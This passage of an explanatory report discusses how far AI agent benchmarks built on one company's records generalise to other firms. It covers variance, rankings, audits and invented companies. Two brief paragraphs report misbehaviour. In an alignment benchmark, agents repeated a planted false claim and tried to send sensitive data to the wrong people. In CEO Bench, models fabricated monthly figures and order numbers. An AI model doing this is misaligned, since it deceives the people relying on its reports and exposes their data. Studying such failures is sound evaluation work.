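Changing only the pass threshold can reverse the order of the three scores. No model in Epoch's November test fully met its employee standard on any task, so if Epoch counted only tasks that did, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 82% to 0%, and from the highest of the three to the lowest. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, another test of professional work, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of tasks but has an overall score of 77.4%. Opus 5.5 passes slightly more tasks than GPT-6 Astra but has a lower overall score,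 so the ranking of models can also depend on the measure used.

GPT-5.5 scored 44.4% on CompanyBench and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, while Opus 4.8 scored 35.9% and 8.3%. Comparing the same models removes the difference in model dates, but the tests still differ in other ways. CompanyBench mostly needs text and data, whereas many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index need 3D models, video or sound. CompanyBench also grades work against a list of checks, while the Remote Labor Index requires it to match a paid professional's finished work. The much lower scores on the Remote Labor Index therefore don't establish that freelance work is harder for AI in general.

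The tests also use different harnesses. The Remote Labor Index gives agents an automated critic and a desktop full of design software, while Epoch gives them a Google account. EnterpriseClawBench's *Main Leaderboard* partly addresses this by ranking combinations of model and harness instead of models alone.

The tasks tested can also change which model comes first. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, which covers fields such as chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading, although they rate it poorly at software engineering. In Epoch's tests, Fable 5.2 finishes well ahead of Astra. Both results could be correct, and a law firm and a research group might reasonably choose different models.

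To find out which kind of work AI does better, an evaluator would have to run the same models in the same harness on all three sets of tasks and report both the criterion pass rate and the complete pass rate. As with AA-Briefcase, people would also have to attempt the CompanyBench tasks under the same rules to establish whether 44.4% is a good score.

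## What a test at one company can show

All CompanyBench scores come from one financial technology firm, and all scores in Epoch AI's tests come from one research group. The company effect is the part of a score due to the company whose data the evaluators used. If an agent averages 50% across many companies and 60% on similar work at one of them, that company's effect is plus ten points. A test at that company alone would produce the 60% without showing that the company accounts for ten of those points.

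### How a company's conditions enter a score

Suppose an agent has to report how many customers left last month. At one firm, the customer database records the date each customer cancelled. At another, customers just stop paying, and the finance team meets once a month to decide which of them have left. The same agent could easily answer correctly at the first firm and fail at the second.

| Condition | Where an agent might do better | Where it might do worse |
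|---|---|---|
| Software | Slack and Jira, which many public web pages explain | A stock-control program that the firm wrote for itself |
| Record-keeping | Staff note each decision on the ticket | Staff decide things in meetings and keep no minutes |
| Conventions | "Active customer" has its ordinary meaning | "Active customer" excludes anyone on a discount |
| Size | One folder of contracts | Forty regional folders with near-identical contracts |
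| Industry | Web software | Marine insurance |
| Language | English throughout | Finnish email about Swedish invoices |
| Period | Last year's records | Records from 2009, under old tax rules |
| Idea of good work | The manager wants a rough figure today | The manager rejects any figure without a source |

The last condition affects the grading more than the work, since the same report could pass at one firm and fail at another. Firms also differ in several conditions at once. A marine insurer may differ from a web startup in all eight, so a low score at the insurer wouldn't show which ones caused it.

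The best evidence that such differences matter comes from programming. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test whose public copies later turned out to contain the fixes. Its public part has 731 problems from 11 software projects, and all the models used the same harness. On some projects every model solved fewer than 10% of the problems, while on others some models solved more than half. With about 66 problems per project, chance could move a score by roughly 12 points in either direction, far too little to explain a gap of 40 points.

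Deng and colleagues suggest that the projects differ in the complexity of their code, the quality of their documentation and the kinds of problem they contain. The projects also use different programming languages. Like a company, a software project has its own tools, habits and written records, and companies probably vary in at least as many ways.

### House rules and general ability

A language model starts every job without information specific to the company, much as an accountant who changes jobs still knows how accounting works but has to learn which of the new firm's spreadsheets people trust. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) lists the information a general-purpose model lacks by default: the company's policies and usual procedures, who holds which role, which systems the company has and how staff handle exceptions.

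A single score mixes missing knowledge of the company with general ability. An agent that puts the wrong number of clinics on Pellwick's sales page may be bad at querying databases, or may query them well but not know that free trials don't count.

In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately at an invented financial technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. They first asked 27 questions for which every rule appeared in the question or a company document. When agents could run code, the four strongest models each answered 22 to 25 correctly.

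They then asked eight questions that each depended on a fact nobody had written down as a rule. One was about the service credit, a discount for poor service, owed to a customer, Dovewood Analytics. The contract record shows a credit of 0%, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer had to open an urgent ticket, up to 15. The customer had opened urgent tickets in four months, so the right answer is 15%.

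Each agent tried the eight questions three times. The best got 18 of its 24 attempts right, but four of the six models got no more than 6 right in either of the two harnesses. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had tied on the first set with 25 correct answers each, but Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led on the second. Being able to run code didn't help those two with the second set, although it had raised Astra's score on the first from 8 to 24. The hardest questions required the agent to choose between similar records, such as three renewal offers, only one of which the customer had signed. On two such questions, the agents gave one right answer in a combined 84 attempts.

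This is good evidence that an agent can be excellent at applying rules but poor at working out which rules and records a company relies on. The test probably exaggerates how often this weakness matters at work, because Gruenbaum and colleagues chose only questions for which the obvious record was wrong, and at most companies the contract record is usually right.

Knowing a company's rule is also different from being good at finding one. Pellwick's rule about free trials is useless anywhere else, so an agent trained on Pellwick's records would lose that advantage at the next company. Skill at finding such rules should carry over better, at least to companies that leave similar traces of them. For an employer, a missing rule is easier to fix than a lack of skill, because somebody can write the rule down and give it to the agent.

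Local conventions can also affect a score through the grader. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, the problem descriptions normally include extra requirements and the names that the project's tests expect the new code to use. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They warn that without the additions the tests can reject working code, so some of the agents' attempts failed because the agents did not guess a project's choices.

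### Conditions that most benchmarks leave out

At many companies, an employee has to learn a rule from one colleague and get the result approved by another. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) examines how often benchmarks include such conditions. It gives the example of a personnel officer who must work out employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some conflict.

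The researchers listed six organisational conditions: dependence on other people's work, who holds the information, who has authority, timing, people's incentives, and changes during the work. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 read the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks.

| What the benchmark's paper does | Number of benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions at least one condition anywhere | 312 | 60% |
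| Says the benchmark itself includes at least one | 118 | 23% |
| Reports a separate result for at least one | 81 | 16% |

About half of the 118 benchmarks include only one of the six conditions, usually in a simple form. All 27 benchmarks that involve authority use formal authority, which in 11 of them is a written policy the agent must follow. Colleagues hold information the agent needs in only four benchmarks. The agent's work depends on someone else's in 19, but only two of these, TheAgentCompany and SWE-Lancer (a 2025 test of freelance programming), involve colleagues in an organisation. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index include none of the six conditions.

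Many prominent benchmarks test things like mathematics and were never presented as representing an office, so the 23% is less bad than it sounds. Of the 523 conference papers that the researchers selected because they were about organisations or games, 77% included at least one condition. Coverage is also improving, from 1 of the 49 prominent benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of the 129 published in 2026.

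The counts are based on one model's reading of papers, not on the tasks themselves. When Barres et al. repeated the process for 40 benchmarks, 94% of the labels for included conditions were the same, which shows that the labels were consistent but not that they were correct. Two of the four researchers work for Mercor, which would benefit from demand for new kinds of benchmark. The finding that benchmarks almost never include colleagues is still credible, because a paper would normally mention them.

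Leaving colleagues out of tests on company data matters because firms differ a great deal in how people share information and approve work. An agent might find the right figure equally quickly at two firms, then wait ten minutes for approval at one and three days at the other. A test without colleagues would give the same result for both, so such tests probably make companies look more alike than they are.

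### Which companies end up in tests

Evaluators can use only the records they can get, and the companies that provide them are unusual in several ways.

Failed startups are mostly small and young, and their last months are rarely typical. Customers leave, one person does three jobs, and tickets stay open, which could make an agent's work harder. But three years of records from a dozen people are much easier to search than a bank's, so it isn't obvious whether testing on failed startups makes agents look better or worse. Spirit Airlines also failed, but it was a much larger company.

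AI firms are also overrepresented, because they are interested in the results and already have the equipment. Epoch AI and the startup behind EnterpriseClawBench both supplied their own work. The largest groups of tasks in EnterpriseClawBench are in product and project management and in engineering and IT. People who build agents for a living probably write clearer requests than most office workers and keep more of their files where an agent can read them, which would raise scores. But their standards may also be higher, which would lower scores. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not represent all organisations.

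Companies that donate or sell their data differ from those that refuse. A firm with chaotic accounts or a lawsuit under way has good reasons to keep its files private. *SWE-Bench Pro* includes 18 private software projects, all from early-stage startups that agreed to sell their code. Because buyers pay more for detailed, linked records, companies that document their work well are also more likely to appear in a test. Finding information is therefore probably easier in these tests than at an average firm.

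*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about the same problem in experiments on people, where researchers often rely on convenience samples (whoever is easiest to recruit). It recommends that each study state which people, tasks and organisations its findings are meant to cover, and what further evidence would be needed to extend them. For company archives, there seems to be no published estimate of how much the choice of companies distorts scores.

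Adding more companies of the same kind doesn't remove this distortion. Suppose an agent would average 60% at startups and 45% at other companies, and startups make up a tenth of all companies:

true average = 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 45% = 46.5%.

An evaluator who tested the agent at 100 startups would get an estimate very close to 60%, with a small margin of error, but that estimate would be more than 13 percentage points too high.

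### Why more tasks don't make up for one company

Even a company picked at random would give an imprecise idea of how an agent does elsewhere. Suppose evaluators test an agent at C companies, with T tasks at each company and R runs of each task. If they pick the companies and tasks at random, then

variance of the average score = company variance ÷ C + task variance ÷ (C × T) + run variance ÷ (C × T × R).

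Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how spread out a set of numbers is. Company variance describes how much the agent's average result differs between companies, task variance how much its results differ between tasks at the same company, and run variance how much they differ between attempts at the same task. Extra runs reduce only the uncertainty from run variance, while extra tasks reduce the uncertainty from both task and run variance. Only extra companies reduce the uncertainty from company variance.

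For an illustration, take standard deviations of 0.10 between companies, 0.40 between tasks and 0.30 between runs. These are round numbers, not measurements. The last two are about as large as they can be when every task is pass or fail, whereas the first is simply a guess. With 64 tasks and ten runs at one company, the same numbers as in CompanyBench, the variance is

0.10² ÷ 1 + 0.40² ÷ 64 + 0.30² ÷ 640 = 0.0100 + 0.0025 + 0.0001 = 0.0126.

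The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this, or about 22 percentage points. For someone who cares only about that company, the first term doesn't apply:

1.96 × √(0.0025 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.10, or 10 points.

A score of 50% would therefore mean a range of 40% to 60% for similar tasks at the same company, but 28% to 72% for companies in general.

| Test, with ten runs per task | Margin for the companies tested | Margin for companies in general |
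|---|---|---|
| 1 company, 64 tasks | ±10 points | ±22 points |
| 1 company, 1,000 tasks | ±2.5 points | ±20 points |
| 8 companies, 8 tasks each | ±10 points | ±12 points |

Writing another 936 tasks at one company would take a lot of work and reduce the margin for companies in general by only about two points. Spreading the original 64 tasks over eight companies would reduce it by ten points, to ±12, if the evaluators already knew how much companies vary. If they had to estimate that from the same eight companies, the margin would be nearer ±15.

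For the exact 64 tasks in the test, only the run variance matters, and the margin is even narrower, at about ±2 points. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on the questions in an ordinary benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. It notes that two models can differ clearly on the first but not on the second. Company data adds a further step, generalizing from similar tasks at the same company to tasks at other companies.

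A test at one company can't show how much scores vary between companies (the company variance). Suppose an agent scores 44% there. The company might be typical, or it might be unusually hard, with the agent scoring 20 points lower than it would elsewhere. Testing more tasks there would make the 44% more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. The usual formula for estimating a variance divides by the number of companies minus one, which is zero here, so it can't give an estimate.

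The ±22 therefore depends on the guess of 0.10. If the true standard deviation between companies were 0.05, the margin would be ±14, and if it were 0.20, the margin would be ±40. The results from the one company would look the same in each case. Evaluators who leave out the first term because they have no estimate of it are in effect assuming that all companies are alike.

SWE-Lancer is a large test with this limit. In 2025, Miserendino, Wang and colleagues asked whether models could earn $1 million from real freelance software engineering. The test is built on work for one company, Expensify, which makes software for expense claims, so C is 1 however many jobs it contains. A model's earnings are good evidence of what it could do for Expensify, because the whole test uses that company's code and way of describing faults. They are much weaker evidence about the freelance market, where another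 client might have a badly documented warehouse system.

### When rankings change from one company to another

Comparing two models at the same company avoids part of the problem. A model's score at a company is roughly

score = overall average + model effect + company effect + model-by-company interaction + chance.

If a company's records are hard for every model, the company effect lowers both scores equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The model-by-company interaction, which is how much better or worse a particular model does at a particular company than the other terms would predict, doesn't cancel. The scores in this example are invented:

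| | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 35% | 56% |
| A's lead | 10 points | 10 points | −6 points |

Both models score 15 points lower at company 2 than at company 1, so A's lead stays the same. At company 3, A does worse than at company 1 but B does better, which no one could predict from a test at company 1 alone. Perhaps A writes better database queries, B reads scanned documents better, and company 3 keeps most of its records as scans.

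The interaction doesn't have to be large to matter. If it has a standard deviation of 0.05 for each model, the margin on a lead measured at one company is

1.96 × √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.14, or 14 points,

even with unlimited tasks. GPT-5.5's lead of 8.5 points on CompanyBench might then disappear at another firm. The 0.05 is again an assumption, and one company can't supply a better figure.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated interactions of this kind between models and harnesses. They measured how reliably a test ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the ranking would hold under other tasks and harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, reliability was 0.148, and an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised it only to 0.153. Across nine benchmarks, unlimited tasks would have added at most about 0.10. But when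 the researchers ranked fixed pairs of model and harness instead, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99.

By the same arithmetic, a test at one firm could rank agents very reliably for that firm and still be a poor guide to how they would rank at other firms. But Hardy and colleagues had no data on companies, so their results don't show how large the interaction between models and companies is. Some of their estimates are also very uncertain, because most of the benchmarks had been run with only two harnesses.

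Business conditions can change a ranking too, at least in simulation. *ERPBench* (2026) has models make decisions for an invented firm in a simulated market. In the Solo setting, DeepSeek's model built the most valuable firms, worth 252 million on average, while Gemini's averaged 169 million. In the Arena setting, which has the same problems but different competitive conditions, Gemini's average rose to 264 million, the highest of any model, and DeepSeek's fell to 235 million.

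In *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 scored about three percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.1 on the public problems, but on the startups' private code, Opus 4.1 solved 17.8% and GPT-5 solved 15.7%. This apparent reversal is weak evidence because the difference on the private code is about 49 problems against 43, which could easily be chance. The cost limits may also have differed between the two sets of runs.

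Different kinds of work within one company can favour different models. At PharmaCo, Claude Opus 5 led overall, but a different agent did best on three of the eight tasks. In EnterpriseClawBench, GPT-5.5 did best on web pages and code, while Claude Opus 4.6 did best on spreadsheets. A company that mostly needed spreadsheets might choose Opus 4.6, even though GPT-5.5 came first overall. Neither result is strong, because Hua and Lian had only 20 to 56 graded criteria per agent for each comparison, and the model that graded the spreadsheets agreed poorly with people on visual work. Rankings probably vary between companies too, but no published test appears to have measured by how much.

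### When one company is enough

A company that wants an agent for its own work only needs to know how the agent performs there. Its software, conventions and standards are part of what it wants to test, so the company effect doesn't count as error. In the earlier example, the margin of error for that company is ±10 points rather than ±22.

A company should test a model in the harness its staff will use. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks across nine harnesses, a difference of almost 30 percentage points. The top thirty entries on the leaderboard were less than nine points apart. One harness beat another with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o, so a company can't choose the best model and the best harness separately and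 assume they will work well together.

The company should also give every candidate agent the same tasks and compare the results task by task. Tasks that both agents pass or both fail don't show which is better. Suppose two agents attempt 64 tasks, and the first passes 13 that the second fails, while the second passes 3 that the first fails. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time, so the first agent is probably better for that company's work.

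Distinguishing between agents with similar scores takes far more tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leading entries each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, and Liu and colleagues couldn't reliably separate any of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty. A company with 64 tasks can't distinguish between agents that similar, but it may not need to, since it could sensibly pick the cheaper one.

Even a company's own archive covers only its past work. Five years of records may include software that staff no longer use and products the company no longer sells. If the company has since moved support from email to chat, tasks from the email years are almost as different from its current work as tasks from another firm.

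A test at one company can also show that something is possible. If an agent deletes a customer's contract during a test at Pellwick, the test shows that the agent can do this, but not how often it would do so elsewhere. Similarly, an agent that reliably closes one firm's monthly accounts disproves the claim that no agent can do such work.

A developer can also use one firm's archive to track its models' progress. If a new model passes 60% of the tasks and the previous model passed 40% under the same conditions, the new model is better at that firm, because the firm's effect on the scores is common to both and cancels out. The developer would still have to make sure the new model hadn't trained on the firm's records.

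A hospital could use the CompanyBench scores to decide which agents to try first. But the margin of error is wider for a hospital than for the financial technology firm where the test was run, and we don't know how much wider. The firm may not be representative of hospitals at all.

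## Checking results beyond one company

A hospital that wanted to check the CompanyBench scores could read some of the tasks on Turing's website, but it couldn't search the archive to see whether the answer key is right. PharmaCo's files and EnterpriseClawBench's tasks are private too. Outsiders have to trust the people who built these tests or find another way to check the results.

### What secrecy hides

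Outsiders can find a lot in programming tests when the tasks are public. Of the 1,865 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues published 731 and held back 858 for later checks. They can't legally release the other 276 because those tasks use startups' private code.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the 731 published tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Software first flagged 286 as suspicious. A researcher working with investigator agents judged 200 of these broken, and engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the published tasks were broken and withdrew its advice to use the benchmark. OpenAI has a stake in the result because its own models compete on the benchmark, but a separate audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*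 also found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

Outsiders can also rerun open tasks. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports results for models run in one simple harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in that harness and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%, although the developers' own figures put GPT-5.4 ahead, 57.7% to 53.4%.

Nobody can run either check on the 276 private tasks without Scale AI's permission. If the same process produced them, a similar share of them may be broken. Office tests have such faults too. Weichsel reports that the experts' reference answers for CEO Bench, Turing's test set at a fictional company, occasionally failed their own scoring criteria.

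Secrecy matters more when the company that writes the answer key also sells training material to the developers it ranks. Turing offers CompanyBench for training as well as testing, and builds its invented companies for both.

Surge AI trained an open model, GLM 4.6, on 1,000 tasks at CoreCraft, the invented hardware retailer, and the model's score on 150 other tasks there rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Its scores also rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three tests unrelated to CoreCraft, so some of what it learned was general. But the larger gain at CoreCraft suggests that a developer that bought practice tasks could gain a large advantage on tests set at the same company without seeing the test questions. This isn't evidence that any seller has favoured a customer, but an outsider couldn't tell if one had.

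### Checking a test without publishing it

The usual objection to publishing a test is that it makes later results unreliable. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that models which had seen the problems in training were more likely to solve them, because they knew details the instructions left out.

SWE-Bench Pro may have the same problem. The best score on its published tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing some of them. Loose tests or knowledge of the expected answers could explain those passes.

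An outside audit avoids publication. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, picks tasks at random, and checks the answer keys against the archive. Suppose the auditor checks 60 tasks and finds no faults. If 5% of all the tasks were broken, the chance of this would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%,

so the true share is probably lower. CompanyBench's published results cover only 64 tasks, few enough to check them all.

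Auditors need to be independent as well as careful. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes nonprofit auditors funded by AI companies, governments and donors. No auditor would depend on a single funder, and AI companies would have no seats on the auditors' boards. Epoch AI has started a smaller effort called Benchmark Reviews, which Elliot Stewart announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. It labels benchmarks "verified", "flawed" or "not enough info". A private test that outsiders can't examine would presumably be labeled "not enough info".

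Evaluators can also release part of a test, though each option leaves something unchecked:

- A published protocol, like the one Hua and Lian released with a sample company, lets others repeat the method elsewhere. It doesn't let them check the original answer key.
- Sample tasks show what the work looks like, but a seller can choose its best ones. Turing provides CEO Bench samples on request. An outsider picking them at random would learn more.
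- A held-out set can show whether models have trained on the public tasks. SWE-Bench Pro's 858 unpublished tasks suit this well because they resemble the public ones. In AutomationBench, Shepard and Salimans made the private tasks harder than the 600 public ones, so a lower private score wouldn't be evidence of training on the test.
- Testing each model only once reduces leaks. According to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, Scale AI normally did this on its earlier private leaderboards. But a single test leaves evaluators unable to measure how much a model's results vary.

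A good audit is probably more useful than the other measures, because wrong answer keys are common and only someone with access to the records can find them.

### What invented companies do better

Evaluators who invent a company don't need to protect anyone's secrets, and they can do several things that are hard or impossible with a real archive.

*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) describes software that generates a simulated company from its industry, size, business model and list of programs, plus a starting number called a seed. The software creates the staff and customers first, then the sales, tickets, calls and messages that connect them. Imitations of products such as Salesforce and Slack each show their part of the same records. The same settings and seed always produce the same company.

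The answers are exact because code calculates them from the finished records. For a question about how many computing jobs failed in one region and haven't been deleted, the generator adds jobs that meet all but one of those conditions, so an agent that leaves out a condition gets the wrong number. If the questions leak, a new seed produces different records and therefore different answers.

A question with an exact answer can still be unfair. One early question required agents to match calls to customers using an identifier that the real products never show. The researchers caught this by checking that agents could reach every fact through the programs. Their limits on the agents may have caused other failures. Each agent had 40 tool calls per question and saw at most 8,000 characters of each result, which makes it hard to add up the lengths of all recorded calls. Of the 891 attempts, 106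 ended without an answer.

Invented companies also make it safer to test harmful behaviour. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 41 tasks, three times each. The researchers recorded and blocked every change an agent tried to make. In one task, they planted Slack messages with the false claim that a solved support ticket had been reopened, and agents repeated it in 47 of 57 attempts. Across all tasks, agents tried to send sensitive data to the wrong people in 249 attempts.

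A frozen copy of a real company would also stop those messages from reaching anyone, but the model's developer would still receive real patients' details whenever an agent opened their records. An invented clinic avoids this because its patients are fictional.

Overall, 40% of the attempts that produced an answer contained a violation, such as a false claim or a forbidden action. The researchers put a trap in every task, so this figure doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave at work. A model can also avoid violations without being useful. Amazon's Nova Pro was among the four models with the fewest violations, but it did the task correctly in only 30 of 123 attempts, compared with 88 for GPT-6 Astra.

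The greatest advantage may be that researchers can control what differs between two tests. In one of Sadon and colleagues' tasks, a customer falsely claims that the company has approved a 20% credit. In a matching version, staff have approved it, so an agent that refuses every credit fails that version. Gruenbaum and colleagues can also create two copies of a company that differ only in whether its staff use Gong, a program that records sales calls, whereas two real companies would rarely differ in only one way.

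### Era by Eon's realism score

These advantages matter less if the invented company is nothing like a real one. Gruenbaum and colleagues therefore gave each company a realism score from 0 to 100, based on five kinds of check.

| What they checked | Example of a realistic pattern |
|---|---|
| Individual fields | Urgent tickets are rare |
| Links between fields | Larger customers spend more |
| Timing | Sales rise at the end of a quarter |
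| Spread of activity | A few customers send most of the tickets |
| Text | A ticket's title and body describe the same problem |

The target values came from Eon's own operational data, published statistics and sometimes estimates. A second program checked for signs of generated data, such as customers named Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3. The researchers used both tools to find the worst faults, fixed them and repeated the process. After five rounds, the average score across 23 companies had risen from 61.8 to 97.0. The share of records the second program flagged fell from 55.2% to zero.

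This is good evidence that the generator improved, but 97 doesn't mean that the companies are 97% realistic, because the researchers adjusted the generator until it did well on their own checks. They tested each change on a seed they hadn't used in development, which guards against tuning to particular companies but not against tuning to the checks. The paper also gives no score for a real company. A real firm that had once imported 5,000 old tickets in one batch, with the same timestamp, might well look artificial.

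The text is another weakness because the software produces it by filling in templates. Gruenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that this can't match the variety and mistakes of human writing. A real employee, for example, might refer to a customer as "the usual lot in Leeds" and expect everyone to understand.

Nor has Era by Eon yet shown how scores vary between companies. The published comparison used one small financial technology company and 33 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 76.8%, but only three of the 36 differences between pairs of models were statistically reliable. All 891 attempts together cost $343, so running the same test at all 23 companies would cost about

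23 × $343 ≈ $7,900.

That would be cheap for this field. The results would show how much agents' scores vary between companies that Eon designed. Scores could vary more or less between real companies.

### From realistic records to realistic work

For CEO Bench, Turing had finance and operations experts write one company in detail instead of generating many. The company, Cirrus Sleep, is a fictional seller of sleep products with more than 1,100 files covering its first financial year. Its accounts match its bank statements, and its payroll matches its staff list. The experts also left in some records that don't agree, because real companies have them.

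Turing has written more than 500 tasks for Cirrus Sleep and published scores for 40 of them. Six models each tried those 40 tasks once. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest average, 41.3 out of 100, and 96 of the 240 attempts scored below 25. The scores give credit for partly finished work, so the average isn't comparable with the 44.4% complete pass rate on CompanyBench.

The mistakes are easy to imagine in a real finance department. One model had only an annual customer figure, so it invented a smooth monthly series that added up to the right total. Another split a monthly revenue adjustment across individual orders with plausible order numbers. Like the unrequested filters on CompanyBench, these mistakes produce figures that a busy manager might accept.

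Similar mistakes are a good sign, but they don't establish that an invented company can stand in for a real one. Builders also decide how hard an invented company's tasks are. In AutomationBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97% on simple tasks and 1.5% on the main test, for which Shepard and Salimans had added misleading records and stricter rules. We can't tell from either score how Haiku would do at a typical firm. Surge AI's training gains don't establish that an invented company is an adequate substitute either, because Surge measured them on other benchmarks rather than in a working company.

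A direct test would start with a real archive and an invented company of the same size, in the same industry and with the same software. Evaluators would write matching tasks for both, such as finding out why a refund failed, and run the same agents in the same harness. They could then compare three things:

1. The average scores, to see whether the invented company is about as hard as the real one.
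2. The order of the agents, to see whether it would lead an employer to choose the same one.
3. The mistakes, to see whether agents fail for the same reasons.

An invented company might rank agents in the same order as a real one even if its work is easier or harder. It would then be useful for choosing an agent, but not for predicting how much work the agent would get right. Turing could compare the two, since it has a real archive and the means to invent a matching company. Gemini 3.1 Pro has scores on both CompanyBench and CEO Bench, but one model on two tests with different scoring isn't enough to compare the order of agents or the difficulty of the work.

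### Testing across several real companies

The other way to check a result is to repeat it at more real companies. CompanyBench, PharmaCo and EnterpriseClawBench each use one company's records, and Hua and Lian didn't repeat their main comparison at the other organisations they rebuilt. SWE-Bench Pro is an exception because its 276 private tasks come from 18 startup codebases, but those tasks cover only programming.

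In 2025, Deng and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones. Chance could explain the gap. Newer models score much higher. Morph, which sells coding tools, lists the September 2026 results for the private tasks. Scale ran these four models in the same harness on both sets.

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
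| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | −10.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | −4.8 points |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | −10.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | −15.7 points |

All four models did worse on the startups' code, and only the drop for Opus 4.6 is small enough to be due to chance. This may be because the models had seen the public projects in training, because some found fixes in the public copies, or because the startups' code is harder to work with.

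The 858 held-out tasks could help separate these explanations, because they come from public projects but nobody has published the tasks themselves. If models did worse on the held-out tasks than on the public ones, training on the published tasks would be a likely reason. If they did equally well on both and worse only on the startups' code, the cause would more likely be the code itself or the models' familiarity with public projects. Scale AI doesn't plan to put the held-out results on its public leaderboards.

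The order of the models changed too. GPT-5.4 beat Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on the public tasks and trailed it by 3.7 on the private ones. Which model does better might depend on the company, but the order can also change when the companies stay the same. The Center for AI Safety found Opus 4.6 ahead on the public tasks when it used another harness.

The combined private score also obscures how much results differ between the startups, which is the most useful information. Scale AI could publish each model's pass rate for each of the 18 startups without naming them or releasing their code. With only about 15 tasks per codebase, each rate would be uncertain by roughly 25 points either way, but differences as large as those between the public projects would still be visible. Even then, the results would cover only startups that agreed to sell their code.

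### What hiring tests suggest

Personnel psychologists have argued about a similar problem for decades. Employers use tests of reasoning, reading or job knowledge to choose between applicants. A hiring test's validity is usually the correlation between test scores and later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

For much of the twentieth century, the same kind of test seemed to work well at one firm and badly at another, even for similar jobs. Many psychologists concluded that a test's validity was specific to each workplace and that every employer therefore needed its own study.

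Frank Schmidt and John Hunter challenged this view in 1977. They argued that much of the variation came from faults in the studies. Many had few participants, supervisors' ratings were unreliable, and employers could measure the performance only of people they had hired. Suppose a test's true correlation with performance is 0.25 at every firm, and each firm studies 68 employees. The typical chance error in a firm's result is about

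(1 − 0.25²) ÷ √67 ≈ 0.11.

Most firms would then find a correlation somewhere between 0.03 and 0.47. One employer might reject the test and another might praise it, even though it worked equally well for both.

Schmidt and Hunter estimated how much variation such faults would produce and subtracted it from the variation between studies. The remainder was often small, which suggested that evidence from one workplace could apply to another. Researchers still dispute these corrections. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that many had been too large, and lowered the estimated validity of general cognitive tests from 0.51 to 0.31.

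In the US, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, also let an employer use a study conducted elsewhere to justify a test if the study is sound and people in both jobs do substantially the same major work. The employer also needs evidence that the test is fair to the groups it recruits from, and must consider whether other differences between the workplaces would affect the result. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring discrimination, probably these.

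The subtraction works for AI agents too. Suppose 20 companies each test the same agent on 40 tasks. It averages 50%, and the standard deviation between companies is 12 points. Chance alone would produce about 7.9 points, so the real differences between companies have a standard deviation of about

√(12² − 7.9²) ≈ 9 points.

If the observed figure were 8 points, there would be little sign of any real difference.

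Schmidt and Hunter's findings are much less useful as evidence about agents. A correlation shows how well a test ranks people, not whether the best of them is good enough. If every agent scored 20 points lower at a hospital than at the financial technology firm, their ranking could stay the same, but the hospital might find none of them good enough to use.

A test built on company records also changes from company to company, whereas applicants at two firms can sit the same reading test. A lower score at one company could therefore come from harder questions or a harder workplace. There are also few leading models to compare, and many come from the same developers. New models replace them within months, so evidence about them goes out of date much sooner than evidence about people's reasoning tests.

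People also learn a firm's habits after they join. An agent that starts every task without access to its earlier work may keep making the same mistake about free trials. Differences between companies could therefore matter more for agents than for employees.

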